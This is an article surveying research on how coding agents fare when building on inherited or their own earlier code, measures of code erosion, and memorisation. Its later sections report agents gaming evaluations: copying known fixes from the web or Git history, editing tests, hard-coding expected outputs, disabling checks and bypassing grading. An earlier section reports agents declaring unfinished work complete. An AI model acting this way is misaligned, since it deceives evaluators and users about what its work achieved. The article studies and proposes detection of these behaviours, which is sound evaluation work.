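Reverting edits one at a time misses some causes of failure. If two edits each break the same test, reverting either one leaves the test failing, so the evaluator would have to revert them together. If the agent left out a necessary change, there is no edit to revert. Reverting a new feature that never worked only removes the feature, so the evaluator has to replace the faulty lines with correct ones.

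Even replacing lines would not have traced the second failure in unidiff to the first. If the evaluator corrected `from_string` after stage 2, the class would still contain the agent's second use of `splitlines()`. The first fault led to the second because the agent imitated its own code, not because one function called the other. To measure this influence, the evaluator has to correct the code before stage 2 and rerun the agent.

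The results for successful runs can still help find edits that might cause trouble later. On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unnecessary for passing the tests. When Goel and colleagues tried additional inputs, 89% of the unnecessary blocks they checked changed the program's behaviour, for example by raising or hiding an error. A later stage could depend on that behaviour. However, 33% of the blocks in the developers' own patches were also unnecessary for passing the tests, so a block can be useful even if no test requires it.

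### Agent-written code that passes the same tests

SWE-Maintain mixes working and broken starting versions, whereas every starting version in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) passes the same tests. The paper's framework, CodeThread, turns an existing benchmark task into two stages. It first removes the contents of the relevant functions and has an agent rewrite them from a description. The agent's version is eligible only if it passes all the pass-to-pass tests and still fails all the fail-to-pass tests. In the second stage, an agent tries to resolve the original issue, once starting from this version and once from the human one.

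Results reported in June 2026 cover Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5 on four benchmarks. Success was lower on agent-written code in 12 of the 16 comparisons, equal in one and higher in three. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro. Across the 406 tasks that all four models could attempt, the average drop was about 5.5 points.

This result is closer to SWE-Maintain's than the two studies' seemingly contradictory conclusions suggest. SWE-Maintain found that agents did about as well on their own code as on the developers' once all earlier tests passed. For the new task alone, it estimated a loss of 1.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval that includes losses of up to 4.0. The reported gain of 2.7 points comes from a slightly smaller set of pairs and also requires the earlier tests to pass.

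CodeThread also makes the agent's code more likely to affect the next task, because the agent rewrites functions that are central to that task. In SWE-Maintain, 55 of the 200 later stages are independent of the earlier ones. More than half of CodeThread's shared tasks come from SWE-bench Pro, which has larger changes than SWE-Maintain. The two results are compatible if the way working code is written matters mainly when the next change affects that code.

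CodeThread's comparison shows a difference in success rates, but the cause of each failure is harder to establish. The clearest warning sign in the agents' code was altered input checks and error handling. DeepSeek-V4 Pro, used as a judge, found that an alteration of this kind was still present and related to the failing test in 20.6% of the cases it examined. Most of the failures had another cause, or one the judge could not identify.

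### Remembering the wrong request

An agent working through a sequence of tasks may keep its conversation from earlier tasks as well as its code. *Beyond Isolated Tasks* (Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with SWE-STEPS, a set of 168 sequences of 3 to 11 pull requests from six Python projects.

The experiment compared three ways of presenting the work. In the first, agents attempted each pull request separately, starting from the developers' code. In the second, they attempted the pull requests in order in one continuing conversation, building on their own code. In the third, they received all the requests at once. The table shows the share of pull requests completed in a subset of 15 sequences, with results from April 2026. All the models used OpenHands.

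| Model | Separately | In sequence | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.25% | 43.75% | 45.00% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 56.25% | 48.75% | 37.50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.75% | 43.75% | 38.75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.25% | 31.25% | 27.50% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 43.75% | 32.50% | 37.50% |

Shastry and colleagues conclude that testing agents on separate tasks overestimates their abilities by as much as 20 points. In this small subset, much of the difference comes from two sequences, both from sqlglot, a library for database queries. Together, the five models completed 57 fewer pull requests in sequence than separately, and 34 of those were in sqlglot. Without sqlglot, the average loss would fall from 14.3 points to 7.7. The effect also appears in a larger set of 50 sequences, where Gemini 3 Flash fell from 56.52% to 36.59%.

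Gemini 3 Pro classified the 45 failures of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on requests given in sequence. It labeled 20 of them (44.4%) "solving previous issues", meaning that the agent worked on an earlier request instead of the current one. In one example from the data library pandas, the current request was to fix a crash in the function `json_normalize`. The agent instead reimplemented `NamedAgg`, a feature from the first request, because it mistook that feature's passing tests for its current requirements.

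Correcting the agent's earlier code would not necessarily prevent this mistake, because the code from the first request already worked. To test whether the earlier conversation causes it, the evaluator can keep the agent's files but clear its conversation before the next stage. SWE-Maintain starts every stage with a new conversation, so its losses can't come from this kind of confusion. SWE-Milestone keeps one session throughout, so this confusion might explain some of its much larger loss.

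### Unfinished work reported as complete

Agents sometimes inherit work that another agent has wrongly declared finished. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies 235 inaccurate claims, 69.3% of the total, as overstating how much the agent had achieved. In one case, an agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded its changes to a different branch from the one the pull request used.

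Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Residual*, measured how well a second agent can complete work that a first agent left unfinished. They collected attempts at tasks from DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, and kept 198 that the first agent had submitted as complete but that failed the hidden tests. The second agent received the resulting files and the original request, with no indication that anything was wrong.

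The table shows the October 2026 results on DeepSWE. The last column is the share of failed runs on unfinished work in which exactly the same tests were failing at the end as at the start.

| Model | Success from a clean start | Success from unfinished work | Same tests still failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% | 76.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% | 78.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% | 58.9% |
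| Kimi K2.8 Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% | 88.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% | 72.0% |

The losses range from 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points, even though the median starting version passed 98.4% of the hidden tests. On Terminal-Bench, they range from 20.6 to 34.9 points.

Agents could often complete the missing parts when they started afresh. They then passed between 72.8% and 88.4% of the tests that the unfinished work had failed, compared with between 14.4% and 47.7% when they started from the unfinished work.

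Li and colleagues call the main problem *acceptance bias*. The agent infers what still needs doing from the existing work, instead of comparing that work with the request. The best evidence comes from files that the reference solution changes but the first agent had not. The second agent changed such files in 40.5% to 47.9% of its clean runs, but in only 6.7% to 15.0% of its runs on unfinished work.

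In one run, Gemini 3.8 Flash was given an unfinished encryption feature that failed 11 hidden tests. The model could pass all 11 from a clean start. In this run, it looked through the changes, ran the project's own tests, which passed, and submitted the work without editing any files. It then reported that it had implemented the feature.

In 11 of 30 sampled failures, GPT-6 Sol identified the fault and tried to fix it, compared with at most 2 of 30 for each of three other models. Evaluators could distinguish failure to notice a fault from failure to repair it by adding a run in which they tell the agent that the work is incomplete, without saying where.

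### Why the measured losses differ

The studies differ in what the agent inherits and which tests count. The last column of the table below shows the loss divided by the score on clean or developer-written code, because an agent that starts with a low score has fewer points to lose.

| Study | What the agent inherits | What counts as success | Loss in points | Share of original score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
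| CodeThread, Patel and colleagues | Rewritten functions that pass the same tests | The next issue's tests | 5.5 on average | 11% |
| SWE-Maintain, Pan and colleagues | One or two of its own changes | The new task's tests | 5.6 | 12% |
| SWE-Maintain, Pan and colleagues | One or two of its own changes | All tests so far | 14.0 | 42% |
| SWE-STEPS, Shastry and colleagues | Its own changes and conversation | New and earlier tests | 14.3 on average | 26% |
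| SWE-Residual on DeepSWE, Li and colleagues | A failed attempt at the same task | All the task's tests | 20.6 to 53.5 | 40% to 78% |
| SWE-Milestone, Deng and colleagues | Up to 22 earlier stages and its conversation | Partial credit for features, reduced by regressions | More than 40 | More than half |

The most important difference is whether the agent has to repair an inherited fault to succeed. SWE-Maintain shows this within a single set of runs. Agents scored 7.6 points lower on the new task alone when their starting code already failed earlier tests. When those earlier tests also had to pass, success fell from 23.7% to 1.9%, a relative drop of 92%. Large losses are unsurprising in SWE-Residual, where every starting version has a fault that the agent must repair.

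The length of the sequence also matters. In SWE-Maintain, each stage follows at most two of the agent's own changes, and the loss was already greater after two than after one. SWE-Milestone's sequences have up to 23 stages, which gives unrepaired faults much longer to accumulate. But the benchmarks use different models, projects and scoring rules, so the difference between their losses can't show how much damage each additional stage causes.

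FeatureLoop's agents did better when requests arrived in stages than when they arrived all at once. This doesn't contradict the other studies, which measure the effect of what the agent inherits. In both versions of FeatureLoop, the agent starts from the same code and builds only on its own work, so the comparison measures the effect of dividing up the requests. Dividing a large job into stages can make it easier, even if mistakes from one stage make the next one harder.

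SWE-STEPS includes both comparisons. On average, its five models completed 54.3% of the pull requests when each was done separately from correct starting code, 40.0% when they were done in sequence, and 37.3% when they were all given at once. The small advantage of working in sequence over handling everything at once wasn't consistent, as two of the five models showed the opposite result.

In FeatureLoop, agents may have done better in stages because the order of work was set for them or because they put in more effort. Extra effort is a less likely explanation in SWE-STEPS, where all five models cost more to run when they handled everything at once. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged $47.08 per sequence that way, compared with $21.46 in stages.

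An evaluator could measure these effects by running the agent on the same tasks in four ways: starting each stage from the developers' code, starting each stage from the agent's own code in a new conversation, giving the full sequence of stages in one conversation, and giving the complete request at once. The evaluator should use the same tests to score all four.

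## Measuring code structure and whether it affects later work

As SlopCodeBench's code-search problem showed, code can pass every test and still be hard to change. Suppose the search tool has to recognise a file's language from its name. For ordinary file names, these two functions return the same answers:

```python
# Version A
def language(name):
    if name.endswith(".py"):
        return "python"
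    if name.endswith(".js"):
        return "javascript"
    return None

# Version B
LANGUAGES = {".py": "python", ".js": "javascript"}

def language(name):
    return LANGUAGES.get(os.path.splitext(name)[1])
```

Supporting another file type means adding a branch to version A or a table entry to version B. One function like version A hardly matters, but an agent that writes every feature that way will produce long functions full of branches.

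In *If coding is solved, what now?*, a post from the software company Earendil, Sebastian (2026) argues that hidden tests give a clear signal of correctness, but judging whether code is sloppy often takes human taste. He adds that asking an AI model to judge code quality rarely works. Most researchers instead use measures that a program can calculate from the source code.

### Complexity, erosion and verbosity

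*Cyclomatic complexity* is the number of independent paths through a function. It usually equals one plus the number of decisions, such as `if` statements and loops. Version A makes two decisions, so its complexity is 3. Version B has a complexity of 1, no matter how many languages it supports.

For SlopCodeBench, Orlanski and colleagues wanted to detect programs in which a few functions hold most of the complexity. They give each function a *mass* and define *structural erosion* as the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10:

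```
mass    = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10
          ------------------------------------------
                    mass of all functions
```

The square root reduces the influence of length, so that complexity matters more. Take a file with three functions:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_rules` | 4 | 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
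| `find_matches` | 18 | 100 | 18 × 10 = 180 |
| `print_results` | 6 | 25 | 6 × 5 = 30 |

Only `find_matches` is above the threshold, so the file's erosion is 180/226, or 0.80.

The threshold makes this score easy to lower. If a developer moved the second half of `find_matches` into a new function, the two halves might have complexities of 10 and 9. The program would still make the same 17 decisions, but its erosion would fall to 0.

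*Verbosity* is the share of lines that are redundant or duplicated. Orlanski and colleagues wrote 137 patterns for wasteful code, such as a variable used only once. They also search for blocks with the same structure. A line that matches several patterns counts once. They based some of the patterns on wasteful code they had seen, including code from agents, so the measure may detect wasteful code better when an agent wrote it than when a person did.

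Both measures can miss unnecessary code, such as a rewritten library function. *KI-Agenten schreiben vorhandene Bibliotheksfunktionen neu* (Dobler, 2026), a German article on newer benchmark results, reports that agents now write better code but rebuild existing library functions in 73% to 100% of solutions. A short, simple copy of a library function doesn't increase erosion, and it doesn't duplicate anything else in the project.

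### How agents' code changed in SlopCodeBench

The first two stages of the code-search problem require only searches for exact text or text patterns (regular expressions). Stage 3 adds searches by code structure. For example, `print($X)` should find calls to `print` with any argument. Stage 4 adds automatic correction of matches and rules that select parts of the code by type.

Regular expressions treat code as plain text, so an agent that built the whole program around them needs a different approach at stage 3. In one solution, the function `find_matches_in_file` had grown to 117 lines by stage 5, with branches for every kind of rule inside a single loop.

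Across the 15 models in the 2026 study, erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 at the start of a problem to 23.7 at the end. Part of that increase is because the programs got bigger, but the average complexity of the most complex function also rose, from 27.5 to 69.0.

In an eight-stage problem called forge, the `main` function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. At stage 1, the function used Python's standard library to read command-line options. By stage 8, the agent had replaced the library with handwritten code that repeated the same two branches for each of seven options.

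The table shows six of the models:

| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Strict success | Core success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% | 62.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% | 60.7% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 2.0% | 28.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 9.7% | 67.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 10.7% | 51.0% |

A model's erosion score is a poor guide to how much working code it produces. GPT-5.5 had the least erosion and the most strict successes, but MiniMax M2.7 and Claude Opus 4.6 had almost the same erosion even though Opus had core success on more than twice as many stages.

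Verbosity includes both wasteful patterns and duplication. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, 24.9% of GPT-5.5's lines match wasteful patterns, and 4.7% are duplicates. Across all the models, agents wrote wastefully from the beginning of a problem, and the density of wasteful patterns grew by only 0.3% over its course. Duplication grew by 96% as the agents increasingly copied their own code.

### Comparisons with developers' code

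Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 Python repositories, sampling up to 30 commits from each.

| Measure | Repositories | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Average verbosity | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Erosion added per sampled commit or stage | 0.0053 | 0.0264 |
| Verbosity added per sampled commit or stage | 0.0022 | 0.0144 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 53% | 77% |
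| Histories in which verbosity rose | 68% | 75.5% |

The difference in average erosion is large, and the popularity of the repositories doesn't explain it. Projects with fewer than 100 stars averaged 0.33, close to the 0.37 for projects with at least 10,000.

The growth rates are harder to compare. An agent adds a substantial feature at every stage, while a sampled commit may change only a few lines, and years of other work may separate it from the next sample. The agents also start with no code. In a small program, one complicated function can account for most of the mass, as in the three-function example, but in a program with thousands of functions it would account for very little of it. A fairer test would have developers write the same 36 programs under the same conditions.

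In SWE-CI, the developers and the agents at least start from the same code and aim to pass the same tests. Chen and colleagues compared each model's code with the developers' code on the problems that the model solved, using two standard measures. *Pylint* scores mostly reflect conventions such as line length and naming. The *maintainability index* combines several measures, including cyclomatic complexity. Of the 20 models, 15 scored higher than the developers on Pylint, but all 20 scored lower on the maintainability index.

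All 20 models also tended to change fewer lines than the developers. Chen and colleagues conclude that the developers' extra lines were investments in better structure. This may be partly right, but the developers' version contains everything they did between the two commits, including work that no test checks. The agents only had to pass the tests, and they were instructed to make only necessary changes. The comparison also leaves out the code for any problem a model didn't solve.

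### Instructions and feedback that lower the scores

Orlanski and colleagues tried two alternatives to their basic prompt. The "anti-slop" prompt told agents to avoid very large functions, heavy nesting, unnecessary checks and similar faults. The "plan-first" prompt told them to plan the work, write a simple solution and then improve its structure. The table compares the basic prompt with the anti-slop prompt:

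| Model | Erosion, basic | Erosion, anti-slop | Strict success, basic | Strict success, anti-slop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 10.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 14.8% | 9.2% |

With both prompts, the agents' code started out better, but erosion and verbosity generally kept rising at about the same rate afterwards. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose code improved between the first stage and the last with the anti-slop prompt. The prompts raised the cost per stage by an average of 12.1%.

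If eroded code caused many of the later failures, reducing erosion this much should have raised strict success. It didn't for any of the three models, and plan-first lowered strict success by an average of 3.6 percentage points. However, the prompts also changed how the agents divided their effort. Time spent tidying code may have caused some failures and hidden a benefit from the better structure.

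*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (November 2026) gave agents feedback on the complexity of their code. A simple reminder had already lowered erosion on SlopCodeBench by 0.13 to 0.38, depending on the model, and the complexity feedback removed nearly all of the rest. Feedback on test coverage, the share of the code run by tests, did not lower erosion, and it raised erosion for three models.

The researchers then checked how much of the improvement depended on splitting functions. For three models, they compared code written with and without the feedback after merging eligible functions that were called from only one place back into the code that called them. Only 8% to 18% of the difference in erosion remained. This doesn't isolate the effect of splitting, but it shows that an agent can respond to the feedback much as in the `find_matches` example, by splitting functions without simplifying the program's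 decisions. An evaluator who gives agents a structural score should therefore judge the resulting code with a different measure.

### Whether complex code leads to more failures

In the Agentic AI Foundation's September 2026 article *Dex Horthy*, Horthy cites SlopCodeBench and a failed experiment at his own company, HumanLayer, as evidence that unattended agents make codebases unmaintainable. By contrast, Pan and colleagues found no measurable disadvantage from agent-written code that passed all earlier tests. They recommend keeping those tests passing, "not reviewing agent code for style or structural drift".

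SlopCodeBench shows that structure gets worse, but offers little evidence that this causes failures. Orlanski and colleagues calculated how well several measures of the code at one stage predicted the pass rate and cost of the next. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship:

| Measure at one stage | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.018 | 0.167 |
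| Complexity of the most complex function | −0.117 | 0.356 |
| Share of duplicated code | −0.042 | 0.114 |
| Total lines of code | −0.212 | 0.502 |

Erosion had almost no relationship with the next pass rate, and using other thresholds and size formulas made little difference. Line count predicted both outcomes better than erosion did. This doesn't show that length causes failures, because longer programs tend to occur later in a problem, when the requests may be harder.

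CodeThread compares agent-written and human-written versions of the same functions, which removes differences between tasks. Patel and colleagues examined 405 cases in which an agent succeeded on only one of the two versions, looking for features of the agent-written version that made failure on it more likely. The odds ratio for cyclomatic complexity was 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 1.61), where 1 means no association. For altered input checks or error handling, it was 1.83 (1.15 to 2.92).

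These results suggest that small changes in behaviour that the tests missed mattered more than tangled code. However, the interval for complexity is wide enough to include a substantial effect in either direction. The type of task may also matter. Building on agent-written code lowered the success rate by an average of 8.2 percentage points on refactoring tasks, which restructure existing code, compared with 4.1 points on bug fixes.

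Pan and colleagues did a similar analysis for SWE-Maintain, using only agent-written code that passed all earlier tests. Agents completed 336 of the later tasks when they started from the developers' code, but failed 36 of these when they started from their own. None of six properties of the earlier change, including its size and complexity, predicted these failures. With so few failures, the analysis could have detected only a strong relationship.

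Agents also completed 53 tasks only when building on their own code. This happened more often when the agent's earlier change was simpler than the developers', or had already touched functions the next task needed. Simpler changes may therefore help somewhat, although Pan and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory.

Both studies use very short sequences, so neither can show what happens after an agent has added to the same tangled function twenty times.

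### Clean and messy versions of the same program

In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) tested the effect of structure more directly. They created six *minimal pairs*, each with two versions of a program that had the same behaviour, design and dependencies. The versions differed in how many rules they broke in SonarQube, a tool that analyses code without running it.

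For three of the six pairs, agents made a clean program messier by merging functions, copying logic and adding unused code, and for the other three they cleaned up an existing program. The tests had to keep passing. Trivedi and Schmitt then prepared 33 tasks in parts of the code chosen for the comparison. The instructions described only the program's external behaviour, so the agent had to find the relevant code itself.

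Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted every task ten times on each version, making 660 runs. It passed an average of 91.3% of the hidden tests on the cleaner versions and 92.1% on the messier ones. The next table shows how the results on the cleaner versions differed from those on the messier versions:

| Kind of task | Tasks | Tests passed | Input tokens | Returns to files already edited |
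|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes across several modules | 14 | −2.6 points | −10.7% | −50.8% |
| Changes in one complex area | 13 | +0.1 points | +1.8% | −20.2% |
| Control tasks | 6 | 0.0 points | +3.8% | −75.0% |
| All tasks | 33 | −0.9 points | −7.1% | −33.8% |

Output tokens also fell by 8.5% overall. The saving in input tokens came from tasks that crossed module boundaries.

Two examples suggest when restructuring helps. In the messier version of one Java library, two functions, each several hundred lines long, chose between operations. The cleaner version split each into about ten named functions. The agent could search for the right name, and it used 35% fewer input tokens. In another program, the clean-up added small functions around the code that launches jobs but left the main logic unchanged. The agent had more places to read and used 8% more input tokens. Splitting a function can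 therefore be useful even if the program makes just as many decisions, provided the new names help the agent find what it needs.

The overall saving is less certain than it may seem from the number of runs. In the control tasks, the relevant code was identical in both versions, yet input tokens differed by 3.8%. Of the other 27 tasks, 16 used fewer input tokens on the cleaner version and 11 used more. If cleanliness had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 44% of the time. Removing differences in comments increased the saving on two of the four pairs that Trivedi and Schmitt rechecked, so extra comments in the messier code don't explain the saving.

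The finding about success also has limits. The agent passed more than 90% of the tests on both versions, which left little room for improvement. Trivedi and Schmitt didn't check whether it had broken any of the project's existing tests, so the study can't show whether messy code causes more regressions. The three pairs made by cleaning up a program hardly differed in complexity. In one, the cleaner version scored 22.2 per thousand lines and the messier version 23.5. These pairs mainly test the effect of smaller faults, such as repeated text and unused code.

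It is also uncertain how well SonarQube's rules identify code that is hard to maintain. *Comparing the Quality of Code Generated by Vibe Coding Tools* (2026) cites a study of 246 projects in which developers fixed an average of only 13% of the issues SonarQube reported.

Trivedi and Schmitt both work for SonarSource, which makes SonarQube. They also chose the programs, created both versions and prepared the tasks, so they had many opportunities to favour clean code without meaning to. The result on success is not the one that would best promote the company's product, so bias is less likely to explain it than to explain the token saving.

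*CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), an observational study of 465 pull requests written by agents, found a similar effect on token use. Agents reviewing code with a poor quality score took more turns and read more text, but didn't raise more comments. The paper also cites earlier research in which AI models restructuring code were significantly less likely to break it if it was healthy. This is evidence that healthy code also helps models make correct changes, although restructuring depends more directly on existing structure than most tasks do.

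Trivedi and Schmitt suggest applying their method to a changing series of tasks to find out whether small costs build up. For example, an evaluator could take an agent's program halfway through a SlopCodeBench problem, make a cleaner version with the same behaviour, and have agents complete the remaining stages starting from each version.

Messy code may be hard for the people responsible for it to work with, even if agents cope well with it. The CodeHealth paper cites a 2019 study in which developers wasted an average of 23% of their time on technical debt, the extra work that results from earlier shortcuts. Patel and colleagues considered having developers build on agent-written code, but they would have had to recruit many people.

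## Ruling out memorised solutions, shortcuts and effects of the setup

A passing test doesn't show how the agent produced its code. The model may have learned the solution during training, or the agent may have looked it up or exploited a weakness in the grading. Two agents' scores may also differ because one had a better harness or a larger machine. Memorised details sometimes appear in the model's written reasoning, and shortcuts often leave traces in the code or the *action log*, the record of the agent's commands and edits. Effects of the setup may leave no trace in the agent's work, so the evaluator has to record the settings.

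### Memorised solutions

In February 2026, OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview had memorised tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, reference solution and tests. GPT-5 then had 15 turns to draw out anything the tested model had memorised. A judge model rated how much task-specific information the tested model revealed, and in the strongest cases a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't disclosed the answer in its prompts.

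All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Given part of one task's description, GPT-5.2 named the Django class and method that the developers had changed and wrote the condition they had added. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment from the astronomy library Astropy. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced the new pattern that Django uses to check usernames.

These examples show that the models had memorised some tasks, but OpenAI doesn't report how many. Also, a model that recites a solution under persistent questioning may not use it when working on the task.

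In one case, GPT-5.2 used knowledge of a later Django release. The hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which wasn't specified in the task description. According to the model's reasoning, Django may have added this parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2" and the repository's code might predate it. Knowledge of a later release can therefore help a model pass a faulty test that an equally capable model without it would probably fail.

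An evaluator can check for memorisation by looking for names or error messages that match the reference solution but appear in neither the request nor the repository. A match may be a coincidence if the name is an obvious choice, and a model can use memorised material without leaving such evidence.

In a sequence of changes, another possible sign of memorisation is that the agent builds a feature before anyone asks for it. This is suspicious only if the earlier requests gave no hint of the feature, which is true of more than half of FeatureLoop's later requirements. A model that remembers how scikit-learn developed could also choose a design at stage 1 that suits stage 10. This would be harder to detect, since the evaluator might mistake it for foresight.

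### Defences against contamination

One defence against memorised solutions is to use only changes that developers made after the model's training data ends. This is difficult for long sequences of changes, because an evaluator would have to wait nearly eight months for a new task as long as the average one in SWE-CI. Later models could train on that task soon afterwards.

Private repositories keep solutions out of public training data for longer, but outside researchers can't inspect the tests or repeat the evaluation. Agents may still find the solution inside the repository. Rajendhran's *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench* describes a benchmark that the software company Superconductor built from its own codebase, where agents recovered solutions from the Git history and pull requests.

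Evaluators can also write new features for an existing repository. When OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, it called for benchmarks that experienced developers build specifically to test models. The surrounding code may still be in the model's training data, though, and the protection weakens once someone publishes a solution. OpenAI suggests putting published tasks behind a password and adding *canary strings*, distinctive text that lets model developers filter the files out of their training data. Canary strings help only if model developers do this filtering.

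A feature that seems new may already exist in a later version of the project. To check for this, Feng and colleagues ran FeatureLoop's finished tests on each project's later public history, up to a recorded cutoff date. They ran quick tests on all the relevant history and slow ones, such as browser tests, on selected versions. They removed a task if any later version passed all its tests.

This search is more reliable than searching for a feature's name, because it can find an implementation that uses different terms. It still leaves some gaps:

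- The later history may contain most of the solution, such as five of six stages.
- A solution may exist in another project or in a copy of the repository.
- A test may fail on a later version because the environment has changed, even though the feature works. Feng and colleagues had reviewers check such cases individually.
- Developers may add the feature after the cutoff date.

An evaluator can reduce the last problem by repeating the search before testing each new model. None of these defences stops an agent from looking up an existing solution during a run. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, points out that this can happen even if a benchmark is newer than the model.

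### Looking up known fixes

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes an AI auditor that read 731 SWE-bench Pro runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting, without being told which had passed. The auditor judged that the agent had retrieved the known fix in 63% of the successful runs, usually from the public web and sometimes from the repository's own history.

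Jain then repeated the evaluation with the history removed and internet access limited to package registries. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Composer 2.5, a model from Jain's company Cursor, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by less than one percentage point.

The 63% therefore overstates how much Opus 4.8 depended on known fixes. Successful runs that retrieved a fix made up about 55 percentage points of its original score, but the score fell by only 14 points, so the model could apparently solve most of those tasks without one. Part of the fall may also have come from the model no longer being able to use the internet legitimately, such as to read documentation. Jain notes that the size of the effect depended on the prompt, and that agents tried more shortcuts when told to work without stopping.

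In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks. They work at Scale AI, which created SWE-bench Pro. One model judged each run, a second challenged its verdict, and another settled disagreements. They counted a violation only if the record showed a specific way around the task, evidence that the agent chose it deliberately, and a connection to the grade.

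The table shows their September 2026 results on SWE-bench Pro. Each percentage is the share of the compared tasks on which at least one passing run contained a violation.

| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

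Most of the decline in violations among the newest models came from using solutions in Git history less often. This doesn't prove that the newer models are more honest, because access to the history and the internet may have differed between runs. Luo and colleagues report the settings as recorded and don't claim that the newer models are better aligned. The newer models also passed fewer tasks, but this explains little of the decline, since Fable 5 had violations on 67% of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed.

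To check the judges, two of the researchers labelled 39 runs. The judges matched all 31 labels the two researchers agreed on. Those were probably the clearest cases, so this is little evidence of the judges' accuracy on difficult ones.

### Altered tests, special cases and SWE-Marathon

An agent can also edit the tests, disable a check in the program, or write code that works only for the values it expects the tests to use. In late 2025, CAISI checked several models for this behaviour, using one run per model on each of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks. o4-mini edited the test files most often, eight times. These edits never helped, because the grader restored the original files. But o4-mini passed five tasks by removing checks or adding code for particular test cases. In one of these, the agent was supposed to fix a bug that made an internal check fail, but it disabled the check instead.

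These shortcuts become more common when agents can't pass the tests honestly. NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, describes an experiment with "impossible" versions of common benchmarks, in which the tests contradict the instructions. Some leading models cheated in most cases. The experiment doesn't measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks.

More recently, an agent in Jain's study obtained the hidden tests and hard-coded the expected error message. In Terminal-Bench, Luo and colleagues found an agent that knew how the correct answer began and invented a constant that made its output match. In both 2026 audits, however, copying known solutions was the main problem on SWE-bench Pro.

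The best evidence on very long tasks comes from Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Marathon*. Their 20 tasks include rewriting the server-management system Kubernetes in Rust and building a clone of the chat program Slack. They estimate that each task would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. In June 2026, they had 13 combinations of model and harness attempt every task five times, for a total of 1,300 runs. Every combination succeeded in fewer than 30% of its runs.

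Each run was given a suspicion score from 0 to 1 with the help of a judge model. In 13.8% of runs the score was at least 0.3, meaning that the agent had taken at least one step towards a shortcut, such as reading a solution file. In 10.2% it was at least 0.85, meaning that the submitted work contained a deliberate attempt to bypass the grading. The second figure is a better measure of cheating, since the first includes agents that may have gone on to do honest work. None of the 132 submissions containing such an attempt passed.

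The rate of these bypasses was 26.0% for GPT-5.5, 22.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7, with 200 runs each. The harness may also matter. Among the failed GPT-5.5 runs that were analysed, shortcuts were the main cause of failure in 57% of those in Terminus 2, an open-source harness, and 24% of those in Codex CLI.

The finding that no shortcut succeeded deserves some caution, because a shortcut that passed the tests and that the judge missed would have counted as an honest success. Desai and colleagues therefore describe their rates as lower bounds.

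### Detecting shortcuts and repairing the task

Each kind of shortcut calls for a different check:

| What the agent does | How the evaluator can detect or prevent it |
|---|---|
| Copies a known fix | Read the action log, since the copied code may pass every test |
| Edits the tests | Grade the code in a separate environment with the original tests |
| Handles only particular test values | Use hidden tests with other values and read the changed code |
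| Disables a check in the program | Read the changed code and test that the check still works |

In a continuous evaluation, a shortcut can remain in the code for many stages. Later tests may expose it, as with the calendar fix that worked only for 2024. If the agent weakens a test file, the grader can ignore the edit, but the agent may keep running the weakened test and miss its own mistakes. The evaluator should therefore compare the agent's test files with the originals after every stage.

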